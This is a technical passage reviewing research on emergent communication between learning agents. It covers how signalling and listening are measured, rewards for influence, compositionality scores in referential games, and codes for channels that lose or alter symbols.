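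The correlation between messages and actions came from the shared hidden layers. For a network to choose well, its last hidden layer must separate games that call for different actions. Suppose one number in that layer is positive when the agent is about to play left and negative when it is about to play right. The message output also depends on that number, so even with random weights it will tend to favour one symbol when the number is positive and another when it is negative. A plot of hidden-layer activity for 100 games showed this separation by action in the shared network, but not in a separate message network.

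With separate networks, speaker consistency nearly disappeared in the smallest and largest games, but about a quarter of it remained in 4×4 games, although Lowe and colleagues write that it disappears completely. Both networks see the same payoffs, which may be enough to keep some correlation.

Messages that arise by accident could still be useful, so Lowe and colleagues checked why the receivers did not use them. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the opponent's action from either the receiver's raw input or its last hidden layer. Removing the opponent's message hardly lowered the probes' accuracy. The opponent's action was already mostly predictable from the payoffs, so the message was redundant.

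The same pattern appeared when the agents could remember the last five rounds and trained with a different algorithm. In 2×2 games, consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the pattern could arise wherever actions and messages share layers, as they often do, but they do not claim that it is common. It is likely in their games because neither agent has private information except its intentions. In a task like the four-sector one, where the sender has information the receiver needs, a high score is less likely to be an accident, but the score alone cannot show whether it is one.

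### How much did the messages matter?

The CIC results support the same conclusion, but they need correcting. Over 1,000 test games, the published figures were:

| Payoffs | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest | Average minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% | 0.022 |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% | 0.005 |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% | 0.000 |

Lowe and colleagues interpret the lowest value as the score of a message with no effect. But the algorithm they print gives an ignored message a score of zero, and its scores can never exceed 0.693 in a game with two actions. The lowest values are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the three vocabulary sizes. Mistakenly weighting all messages equally and using $p(a \mid m_j)$ in place of the formula's $p(a, m_j)$ inside the logarithm would add exactly these amounts. This is a guess, but whatever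 the cause, only the excess over the lowest value is informative.

In 2×2 games the excess averages 0.022, about 3% of the maximum. The messages had a small effect in about one game in nine. If those games accounted for the whole excess, the messages' average influence in them would be about 0.2, less than a third of the maximum. In 8×8 games the messages had no measurable effect.

The offset also makes comparisons between these figures and later ones misleading. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), for instance, calculates CIC as ordinary mutual information, so an ignored signal scores zero.

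### Why silence is a poor test

Lowe and colleagues advise against testing for listening by cutting the channel after training and checking whether performance drops, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. Suppose that in the four-sector task each of the symbols A to D adds the same amount to the vehicle's score for driving on, so the vehicle treats all four alike. If an experimenter replaces the symbol with zeros, the extra amount vanishes and the vehicle may stop, as if it had been listening. Lowe and colleagues' own formal definition of listening has this weakness, since it compares a receiver's policy after a message with its policy after a row of zeros.

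They recommend training two teams from scratch, one with a channel and one without. If the channel raises the reward, the agents are both signalling and listening. If it doesn't, the agents with the channel may still be communicating, since the other team can reach the same reward through a fixed convention that needs no messages.

To find out what the messages do, researchers should change the situation and see whether the message changes, then change the message and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes. Inspecting the network is rarely enough. If all the weights that connect the message to the receiver's first layer are zero, the message cannot affect the receiver's behaviour, but large weights don't show that it does. In the matrix games, those weights were about as large as the ones for the payoffs, even though the messages had almost no effect.

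CIC is also limited because it considers only the receiver's next action. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) argues that people hear news all day but seldom act on it immediately, so a good listener may use a message much later or rightly ignore it. Lowe and colleagues suggest following the receiver's behaviour for longer and trying a sample of messages instead of all of them, but they did not test this.

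*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters whether messages are compared with silence or with each other. Pairs of copies of the same language model exchanged ten numbers each, then played 2×2 games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The four models, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, did not learn a protocol from reward, so this is not emergent communication in the strict sense. For each combination of model, game and assigned personalities, the experimenters tested whether a receiver's choice depended on the most frequent number it had received. In one-shot games, the choice depended on that number in 21 of 60 combinations when the models wrote the numbers to communicate, and in none of 53 when a random generator produced them.

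The random numbers still affected behaviour. Two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated at least 85% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma under every other condition, but only about 60% when they received random numbers. A comparison with silence would therefore suggest that the random numbers communicated something, though which numbers were sent made no detectable difference.

In 23 of 57 combinations, receivers also responded to numbers from a model that had been told only to write a random sequence, so their sensitivity did not depend on the sender being told to communicate. Some of the dependence between messages and choices may not come from receivers using the messages. The second model saw the first one's numbers before writing its own, so the first model's choice could match the second's numbers simply because both depended on what the first had written.

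Papers still use the terms signalling and listening, but they measure them in different ways. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "speaker consistency" as how similar an agent's messages are when the same type of event occurs. An agent that always sends the same message would get a perfect score on this measure but zero on the original one.

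### Rewarding influence

If influence on the receiver is a sign of communication, one might train agents to seek it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this at about the same time as Lowe's group was writing, and Lowe and colleagues took the term "causal influence" from them. Agent $k$ receives an extra reward for the effect of its last message on every other agent $j$:

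$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\;\big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\right].$$

Here $s_t^j$ is what agent $j$ sees. The first distribution gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions given the message it received. The second averages those probabilities over all the messages $k$ might have sent, weighted by how likely each message was. In the left-right example, the sender earns 0.37 for sending A, the same as the CIC. In general, the expected influence reward equals the mutual information between the message and the action.

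Agent $k$ trains its messages on $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the game, $c$ is the reward for influencing other agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. It trains its actions on $e$ alone. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through a channel should therefore be useful to the receiver, which can ignore any message that does not help it earn more.

They tested five self-interested agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when the agents have picked most of those nearby. The group's final reward was:

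| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No channel, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Channel and influence reward | 166 | 951 |

Agents that trained their messages only on the game's reward learned more slowly than those with the influence reward, and earned less for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting for $\alpha$ was zero, so the agents learned their most useful messages without any direct reward for apples. Each figure comes from the best of many settings, with five runs, and in Harvest the experimenters left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score well because one fewer agent depletes the trees.

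Influence was rare, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. An agent's symbols were clearly related to what others did next only at those moments, so a measure averaged over a whole game could easily miss the relation. Over 100 training settings, agents that were more open to influence also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but an agent that learns well in general might both read messages better and collect more apples.

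The influence reward did not work in every game. As described earlier, it failed in all 50 runs of the digit-sum task, and Eccles and colleagues found no significant gain from it in their treasure game. The games differ in so many ways that these results do not show what makes the reward succeed.

### Rewarding signalling and listening separately

The two extra objectives of Eccles and colleagues, one for the sender and one for the receiver, take the following form. Let $x_t$ be everything an agent has seen, done and received so far, and $x'_t$ the same history without the messages. A sender with message policy $\pi_M$ minimises

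$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\lambda\, H(\overline{\pi}_M) - \big(H(m_t \mid x_t) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2\right],$$

where $\overline{\pi}_M$ is its average message policy over all situations and $\lambda$ is a weight. The two terms stand for variety overall and a set level of randomness in each situation. A receiver with action policy $\pi_A$ minimises

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \left|\,\pi_A(a \mid x_t) - \overline{\pi}_A(a \mid x'_t)\,\right|,$$

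where $\overline{\pi}_A$ is an estimate of its policy without the messages.

To make this estimate, they ran the receiver's network with zeros in place of the messages. Unlike in the silencing test, they also trained the network on these zero inputs to predict what the receiver does when it has the messages. Zeros are therefore a normal input for the network, and its output approximates the receiver's average behaviour. The comparison also covers all the messages so far, whereas the CIC of Lowe and colleagues covers only the latest.

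In the digit-sum task, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel. The receiver's potential gain was the extra reward that a perfect receiver would earn from the sender's current symbols. The sender's was the extra reward that a perfect sender would earn over a random one, given how the receiver currently reacts. Without the new objectives, both gains stayed low throughout training. With the listening objective, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed, while the signalling objective reversed this order. These results support the idea that each objective works through the other agent.

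In the treasure game, the share of good runs was 64% with the listening objective alone, 84% with the signalling objective alone, and 94% with both. Eccles and colleagues also tested the finished protocols by changing the messages. In a typical run, one of the five symbols meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After 100 steps of a game, they replaced all the finder's messages with the symbol most closely tied to one tunnel. The collector then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left unchanged. In the best run, it took 41 steps instead of 85. The collector knew the symbol from training, so this test avoids the problem with silence.

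Agents trained to listen will score well on measures of listening, so those scores are no longer good evidence that the communication is useful. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of making actions depend on messages harm performance, especially before the sender has a good protocol. They therefore judged their objectives by how often the agents solved the task. A receiver on an unreliable link has a further reason not to react to every message, because some arrive damaged. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) estimates the mutual information between messages and the receiver's behaviour, to make the most of intact messages while limiting the harm from damaged ones.

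## Referential games: what messages encode and how structure is scored

In the matrix games, agents could do well while ignoring each other's messages. In referential and reconstruction games they can succeed only by using the messages, but the score does not show how the messages carry the information. A message might be compositional, with each part standing for part of the meaning, as in "red circle", or it might be an arbitrary label for the whole object, like a catalogue number. Someone who understands "red square" and "blue circle" can work out what "red circle" means, whereas an arbitrary label has to be learned separately for each object. Much of the research on these games is about whether agents invent compositional messages, and whether they need them.

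### Objects made of attributes

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) used a reconstruction game. Each object had two to four attributes, and each attribute had 4 to 100 possible values. The sender received the object's values and sent a string of three to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 5 to 100. The receiver read the string and named the value of every attribute. The receiver learned from the gradient of its error and the sender by REINFORCE, so no gradient crossed the channel.

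In each setting, the agents trained on 90% of the possible objects, and the other 10% was held back for testing. For example, if the agents had seen blue triangles and red circles but never a blue circle, the sender had to produce a new message for the blue circle and the receiver had to understand it. Chaabouni and colleagues trained ten pairs in most settings and tested only the pairs that got more than 99.9% of the training objects right.

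With two attributes of ten values each (100 objects), the agents got none of the unseen objects right, but with 100 values each (10,000 objects), they got almost all of them right. Training on more examples does not fully explain the difference. Chaabouni and colleagues also drew 10,000 objects from sets of different sizes, and accuracy on unseen objects was 92.7% for a set of 10,000 possible objects, 66.7% for 19,600 and 22.8% for 40,000. In the larger sets, the agents saw each value combined with a smaller share of the others, which gave them less evidence that the attributes vary independently.

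The successful languages were never as compact as they could have been. Two symbols from a vocabulary of 100 are enough to name 10,000 objects, but no pair of agents learned to do this. In settings with at least 625 objects, the smallest channel that worked allowed an average of 5.9 times as many messages as there were objects.

### Three scores for structure

Researchers most often measure compositionality with topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count the attributes in which the objects differ and the fewest edits (inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol) needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the Spearman rank correlation between these two lists of distances. It is high if similar objects have similar messages.

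Chaabouni and colleagues added two scores that test for particular kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in the message is about one attribute only. For position $j$, let $s_j$ be the symbol there, $a_1^j$ the attribute about which it carries the most information and $a_2^j$ the attribute about which it carries the second most. For messages of length $L$,

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

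Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores symbol order. It uses the same formula but replaces $s_j$ with $n_j$, the number of times vocabulary symbol $j$ occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary instead of the positions.

Two colours and two shapes are enough to see how the scores differ. Each of these three languages gives every object its own message:

| Object | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
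|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | aa | rq |
| Red circle | ab | bb | cr |
| Blue square | ba | ab | qu |
| Blue circle | bb | ba | uc |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

In language 1, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Objects that differ in one attribute have messages that differ in one symbol, so topographic similarity is 1. The language's bag-of-symbols score is 0 because "ab" and "ba" contain the same symbols and only their order distinguishes a red circle from a blue square.

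In language 2, the red square and the red circle share a colour, but their messages, aa and bb, differ in both symbols. The messages for the red square and the blue circle differ in only one symbol, although the objects share neither attribute. In the order of the table, the distances between the six pairs of objects are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and those between their messages are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, which gives a correlation of −0.5. Positional disentanglement is 0.5 because the first symbol gives the shape, while the second on its own gives no information about either attribute.

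Language 3 has one symbol for each value (r for red, u for blue, q for square, c for circle) and puts them in any order. It is compositional in an obvious sense, but its positional score is 0. Its topographic similarity is undefined because every message is two edits away from every other, and a correlation can't be computed when the distance between messages never varies.

The scores depend on how the researcher describes the objects. In Language 2, two equal symbols mean red and two different ones mean blue. As the second symbol, "a" always means "either a red square or a blue circle". If the researcher listed that property as an attribute instead of colour, the same messages would have a topographic similarity of 1. A low score therefore shows that a language does not follow the attributes the researcher listed, but the language may follow others.

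### Structure, generalisation and new learners

The three scores were only weakly correlated on the languages that agents invented. Across all successful runs, topographic similarity correlated at 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols score and at 0.08 with the positional score.

Chaabouni and colleagues then compared the scores with accuracy on unseen objects. Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant correlation for any score. With ten pairs per setting, however, a correlation has to be nearly 0.8 to pass their 1% threshold, so this is weak evidence that the scores and accuracy are unrelated. The range of scores among successful languages is stronger evidence that agents did not need a compositional language to describe new combinations. With two attributes of 100 values and messages of three symbols, languages with more than 98% accuracy on unseen objects had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72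 and topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

High positional scores went with good generalisation. With 90% of the languages that scored above 0.5 on this measure, agents got more than 80% of unseen objects right, compared with 50% of those above 0.5 on the bag-of-symbols score and 11% of those above 0.5 on topographic similarity. These figures pool results from all settings, including small sets of objects where agents generalised badly whatever their language, so they partly reflect which settings produce high scores.

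Chaabouni and colleagues exchanged symbols between messages in a language with a positional score of 0.70 to see how its partial structure worked. The receiver got the first attribute right 89% of the time when only the third symbol was kept in place, and the second attribute right 68% of the time when only the second symbol was kept. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but it resolved cases that the others left ambiguous. When it and an attribute's main symbol were both in place, the receiver got that attribute right every time. In a language that generalised equally well but had a positional score of 0.05, exchanging any one symbol left both attributes right in only 3% to 8% of cases. This test measures listening as well as signalling. It also largely avoids the problem with silencing a channel, because every position still holds a symbol that occurs there in real messages.

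Compositional languages were easier for new receivers to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs that generalised well, froze each sender, and trained new receivers from scratch on its messages. The higher a language's positional score, the faster a new receiver learned it (correlation 0.87) and the better it did on unseen objects (0.80). For learning speed, the correlation fell to 0.71 for a much smaller receiver and 0.35 for one of a different design. The other two scores gave similar correlations. With messages of 12 symbols, the correlations were weaker and many were no longer significant.

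The experimenters did not choose how structured each language was, so some other property may have made a language both structured and easy to learn. Two members of the team, Kharitonov and Baroni, tested hand-made languages instead and reached a different conclusion in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020).

### Larger populations and stronger pressures

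In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni and colleagues argued that experiments need to be larger in several respects, including the number of agents, to resemble the evolution of human language. They trained populations of up to 100 agents. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) lists this work among studies confirming that compositional languages are easier to learn. But larger populations did not consistently improve generalisation or ease of learning, according to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024). *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) also found that simply adding agents did not consistently improve the language.

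Agents seem able to agree on a language even in large populations, though a shared language need not have any structure. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents succeeded 99.0% of the time in a population of 10 and 95.9% in a population of 1,000, and a score for how much they shared conventions stayed between 91% and 92%.

Training agents specifically for structure has had modest effects. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) used computer-generated images that vary in six attributes. The receiver had to reconstruct the image after every symbol. New senders learned from the images the receiver reconstructed from the old sender's messages, and got a bonus for sending messages that differ from one another. Topographic similarity rose from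 0.244 to 0.292, and the number of symbols needed for a near-best reconstruction fell from 10 to 7.

### Codes that don't follow human concepts

Photographs don't come with a list of attributes to compare messages with. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated an earlier experiment with the two-photograph game that Zaiem and Bennequin describe, pairing photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The agents received the output of a network that had already learned to recognise objects, not the raw photographs, so one would expect them to develop words for kinds of objects.

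Bouchacourt and Baroni computed how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender, in the receiver and in the original input, then correlated the results. After successful training, the sender's and receiver's similarities matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) but matched the input's much less closely (0.33). For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

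The experimenters then replaced the photographs with random noise. The agents still identified the target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, such as another beaver. This should force the agents to communicate about kinds of objects, but agents trained on it also succeeded with noise 87% of the time. When the experimenters swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, so the sender was probably comparing the two images rather than describing one.

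The agents' success on noise images proves that they did not need concepts to win. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that agents can win such games with something like a hash code, a short code that distinguishes images without describing them. The agents may still have used some concepts, though. Pairs trained on identical photographs still succeeded 72% of the time when the receiver saw a different photograph from the sender, so their messages carried some information shared by photographs of the same thing.

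Low-level features also showed up in messages about sounds. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026), the sender heard a sound and sent a string of bits to a receiver that had to find the matching image. The messages varied with the sound's pitch, though the receiver could not hear it. Pitzer and Mihai also flipped individual bits and concluded that each bit's meaning depends on the bits around it. In one case, flipping a single bit reduced the receiver to guessing, but that bit was normally 0 for every class, so it carried almost no information about the class. A simpler explanation is that the receiver had rarely received a message with that bit set to 1. Lowe and colleagues identified the same problem with replacing messages by silence.

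### Restricting the channel

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tried to push agents towards readable messages. There were 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answering agent saw the object, and the questioning agent had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Each sent one symbol in each of two rounds. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and reached 100% accuracy on them in all three conditions:

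| Condition | Question symbols | Answer symbols | Both attributes right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabularies | 64 | 64 | 25.6% |
| One symbol per attribute and per value | 3 | 12 | 38.5% |
| Four answers, no memory between rounds | 3 | 4 | 74.4% |

With large vocabularies, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Vocabularies of 3 and 12 symbols seem suited to a compositional language, but the agents didn't develop one. The questioner used only the first round to communicate which attributes it wanted, and the answerer's second symbol had no meaning without its first.

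In the last condition, the answerer could not tell the first round from the second, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner now used X to ask for colour and Y for shape. An answer of "1" meant blue after X and triangle after Y. People could read this language and predict the dialogue for an object the agents had never seen.

Restricting the channel is one way to get generalisation, but Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found no sign that a large channel harms it once there are enough objects. They warn that failures in small worlds may come from a lack of variety. Kottur and colleagues used only 64 objects, with about 13 unseen ones for testing. Their restrictions did make the code readable, but accuracy on unseen objects is little evidence of readability.

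### Long messages for common things

People tend to use short words for common things, a regularity called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether agents do the same. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 items, and the most common item came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. It could stop its message at any point, up to a limit of 30 symbols including the end marker. The agents did the opposite of what people do. They sent long messages for everything, and the longest for the most common items. The average lengths, weighted by how often each item occurs, were as follows for an alphabet of 40 symbols:

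| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

The sender had no reason to be brief, because long messages were not penalized, and long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart. Even in untrained receivers, the agents' long messages produced internal states further apart than those for English words, random strings or the shortest code. Untrained senders did not favor long messages and behaved like random typists, so the preference for length came from the receiver. The messages were also full of repeated symbols, which suggests that most of their length carried little information.

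The length penalty added $\alpha$ times the number of symbols to the training error, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the table. The most common items then got the shortest messages. Training was slower and succeeded less often, and with a large enough $\alpha$ the agents failed to communicate at all. These results come from one kind of recurrent network, and other designs may produce messages of other lengths. The results still show that agents will not keep messages compact without a length penalty. Repeated symbols can be worth the extra length when the channel loses some of them, as later experiments with noise show.

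### Matching words with concepts

Concept best matching is a more direct way to read a language. It finds the pairing of the agents' words with human concepts that best fits a set of messages and the English phrases for the same objects. A score of 1 means that each word stands for exactly one concept. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2025) uses this score to evaluate a two-step training method. The sender first sees several objects that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and learns a word for that concept. It then combines these words to describe whole objects.

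| Objects | Training | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Concept matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | Second step only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lists of five attributes | Both steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | Second step only | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Coloured shapes | Both steps | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| QR codes | Second step only | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| QR codes | Both steps | 0.95 | 0.17 |

For the attribute lists, the agents reached perfect accuracy even without training on the second step. Their words matched the concepts perfectly, but their positional disentanglement was only 0.05 because the words came in no fixed order, as in language 3 above. The positional score alone would not have revealed the structure. The QR codes encode the same kind of attributes, but in a pattern that doesn't show them separately. The agents described new QR codes almost perfectly with words that did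 not match the concepts, which is another case of generalisation without compositionality.

In this method, the experimenters choose the concepts, group the training objects by them, and set the message length to the number of concepts. The results therefore show that agents can learn a compositional language if the training data isolates each concept, but not that they will find the concepts themselves. The structure nearly vanished when the first step used one object at a time instead of two. Results on real photographs were less clear.

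### Translating messages into English

Concept matching handles one word at a time, but Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated whole messages in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. Their agents played referential games with photographs, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers gave the translation system a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no information about which caption belonged to which message. Similar systems can learn to translate between human languages without paired sentences.

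They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with human captions of the same photograph. The agents' messages scored between 6.08 and 9.21, depending on the game, while messages from untrained agents scored 0.071. These scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English. The translations often got the main subject right but added things that were not in the picture, such as a mouse.

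A system trained on thousands of captions can produce a plausible one from very little information. The comparison with untrained agents shows that the trained agents' messages had some pattern the system could use, but not how much of each translation came from the message. One could check this by scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph. For future work, Levy and colleagues propose translating a message into English and back, then using the receiver to measure how much of the original survives.

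Languages with higher positional and bag-of-symbols scores were, if anything, harder to translate. Levy and colleagues suggest this is because messages in these languages contain more detail.

### Languages in a grid world

In most of these games, one agent only sends and the other only receives. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) let both agents send and receive while moving around a grid of 25 cells. The grid contained two items with different scores, and each agent could see the score of only one. The agents had to pick up the more valuable item together, and each could send one of four symbols at every step. They learned separately, with no shared gradients.

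Two agents that had trained together succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded 6.5% of the time. Each agent had learned to send one code and understand another, so it couldn't understand its own messages. Adding a third agent to the training raised success with a copy to 94.4%, and occasionally training agents with copies of themselves raised it to 96.8%. The problem doesn't show up in success rates between training partners, so finding it required a test with a new partner.

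Topographic similarity also rose with the number of agents, up to about six, when agents trained only with others. This differs from the referential-game results described earlier, possibly because each agent here has to both send and understand messages.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict facts about the game from the agents' messages. It predicted the items' positions and scores better than chance, and in a second game it did the same for when each item had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about things the partner could not see, but the classifier's success does not show that the partner used it. To test that, the researchers also trained agents without a channel, the comparison Lowe and colleagues recommend. In games where both items had high scores, so that seeing one gave little clue to the other, agents with a channel succeeded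 85% of the time and agents without one 40%. Agents without a channel that could see each other succeeded 60% of the time, so some of what the messages conveyed was also available from watching the partner move.

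## Referential games with lost symbols: repetition, structure and repair

In the referential games described so far, every symbol reached the receiver intact. If the channel damages some symbols, a sender can protect its message by repeating itself or by using a code in which the surviving symbols still narrow down the answer. A receiver that can reply might also ask for the missing part. Researchers who trained agents on damaged messages disagree about which of these protections the agents learn.

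The studies also damaged messages in different ways. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) used substitution, in which the channel replaces a symbol with another from the same vocabulary. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) used erasure, in which the receiver sees a gap where the symbol was. *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality* (Klamra, Keur and Alhama, 2025) compared erasure with deletion, in which the symbol disappears and the later symbols move up to fill its place.

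| | Kuciński and colleagues | Vital and colleagues | Klamra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's input | Picture of a coloured shape | Photograph | List of a concept's attributes, or picture of a coloured shape |
| Receiver's task | Name the colour and the shape | Find the photograph among 16 to 1,024 | Find the object among 5 |
| Message | 2 symbols from 5 | 10 symbols from 20 | At most 2 to 5 symbols from 10 |
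| Damage to each symbol | Substitution, 0–30% | Erasure, 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | Erasure or deletion, 0–30% |
| Training | Gumbel-softmax, with gradients across the channel | REINFORCE for each agent separately | Gumbel-softmax, with gradients across the channel |
| Credit for partly right answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs per setting | 100 | 10 | 20 |

### Why a vanished symbol is worse than a gap

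In the simplest code from the previous section, the first symbol gives the colour (a for red, b for blue) and the second gives the shape (a for square, b for circle), so a red circle is "ab". The channel can damage the first symbol in three ways. With an erasure, the receiver gets a gap followed by "b" and can tell that the object is a circle, but not its colour. With a deletion, it gets only "b", which could be left over from "ab", "ba" or "bb", so three of the four objects are still possible. With a substitution, it gets "bb", the valid message for a blue circle, and cannot detect the error.

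Deletion is never easier to cope with than erasure, because a receiver that sees gaps could ignore them and would then have exactly what deletion leaves. Deletion is harder mainly for codes that rely on position, because it shifts the later symbols. The shift does no harm if every value has its own symbol, such as "c" for circle wherever it appears.

Information theory sets a limit on what any code can achieve. The capacity of a channel is the largest number of bits per symbol that a sender can get through reliably with long messages. For an alphabet of $K$ symbols and an erasure probability $p$, it is

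$$C = (1-p)\log_2 K.$$

A four-symbol alphabet carries at most 2 bits per symbol on a perfect channel, and at most $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits if the channel erases a quarter of the symbols. If the channel instead replaced a quarter of them with random other symbols, the limit would be about 0.79 bits, because the receiver would not know which symbols had been changed.

### What repetition and structure are worth

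Suppose each object has one of four colours and one of four shapes, the sender uses one symbol for each attribute, and the channel independently erases each symbol 25% of the time. Both symbols arrive in $0.75^2 = 56\%$ of messages. If the sender sends each symbol twice, the receiver misses an attribute only if both copies are erased, which happens 6.25% of the time. It then gets both attributes in $0.9375^2 = 88\%$ of messages, but each message is twice as long.

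Some codes protect messages more efficiently than repetition. If the colours and the shapes are each numbered from 0 to 3, a third symbol can give the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 3. Any two of the three symbols then identify the object, and at least two arrive 84% of the time. A different code, which does not use this sum, has four symbols, any two of which identify the object, so the object can be identified 95% of the time. But the structure of the objects is harder to see in its messages. Any two messages differ in at least three of the four positions, even if the objects differ only in colour. If the distance between messages is the number of positions in which they differ, the topographic similarity of this code is about 0.4, compared with 1 for the repeated code.

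A structured code does not necessarily lose less information when a symbol disappears. In another code from the previous section, "aa" meant red square, "bb" red circle, "ab" blue square and "ba" blue circle. If the first symbol of "aa" is missing, the object may be a red square or a blue circle. With the structured code, it may be a red square or a blue square. A receiver that must name the whole object is right half the time with either code. The two codes also do equally well if the receiver must pick the object from randomly drawn candidates, because a random distractor is as likely to fit one pair as the other.

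If the receiver earns half a point for each correct attribute, it does better with the structured code. It is certain of the shape and guesses the colour, which earns 0.75 points on average, while with the other code it can average at most 0.5. Structure therefore helps only when partly correct answers earn points.

### A proof that noise can favour structure

Kuciński and colleagues proved two theorems about this kind of game. The first concerns learning without noise. If every combination of colour and shape is equally common, shuffling the objects' labels leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The data therefore provide no basis for preferring colour and shape over some stranger pair of attributes, such as the one that makes the "aa, bb, ab, ba" code look structured. Any preference for colour and shape has to come from elsewhere, such as how the receiver is built or scored.

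The second theorem shows that scoring by attribute is enough if the channel is noisy. Let $f$ be the object's attributes, $f'$ the receiver's reading of the damaged message, and $\rho(f', f)$ the number of attributes it gets wrong. The agents minimise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[H(\rho(f', f))\right],$$

where $H$ is a penalty that grows with every additional mistake. Among all codes that give each object its own message, the ones that minimise $J$ are exactly the compositional ones. The theorem assumes that there are as many symbols per message as attributes and as many symbols in the alphabet as values per attribute. It also assumes that the receiver decodes perfectly, apart from the noise, and that the noise is not extreme (below 75% for four symbols).

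The proof relies on small changes to a message being more likely than large ones. With four symbols and 10% substitution, a two-symbol message has a $0.9 \times 0.1/3 = 3\%$ chance of turning into a particular message that differs in one position, and about a 0.1% chance of turning into one that differs in both. The best code therefore assigns the nearest messages to the most similar objects, so that the most likely errors change only one attribute. If a code breaks this rule, some likely error leads to a very different object while a less likely one leads to a similar object. Swapping the messages for those two objects lowers the penalty, so the code wasn't the best.

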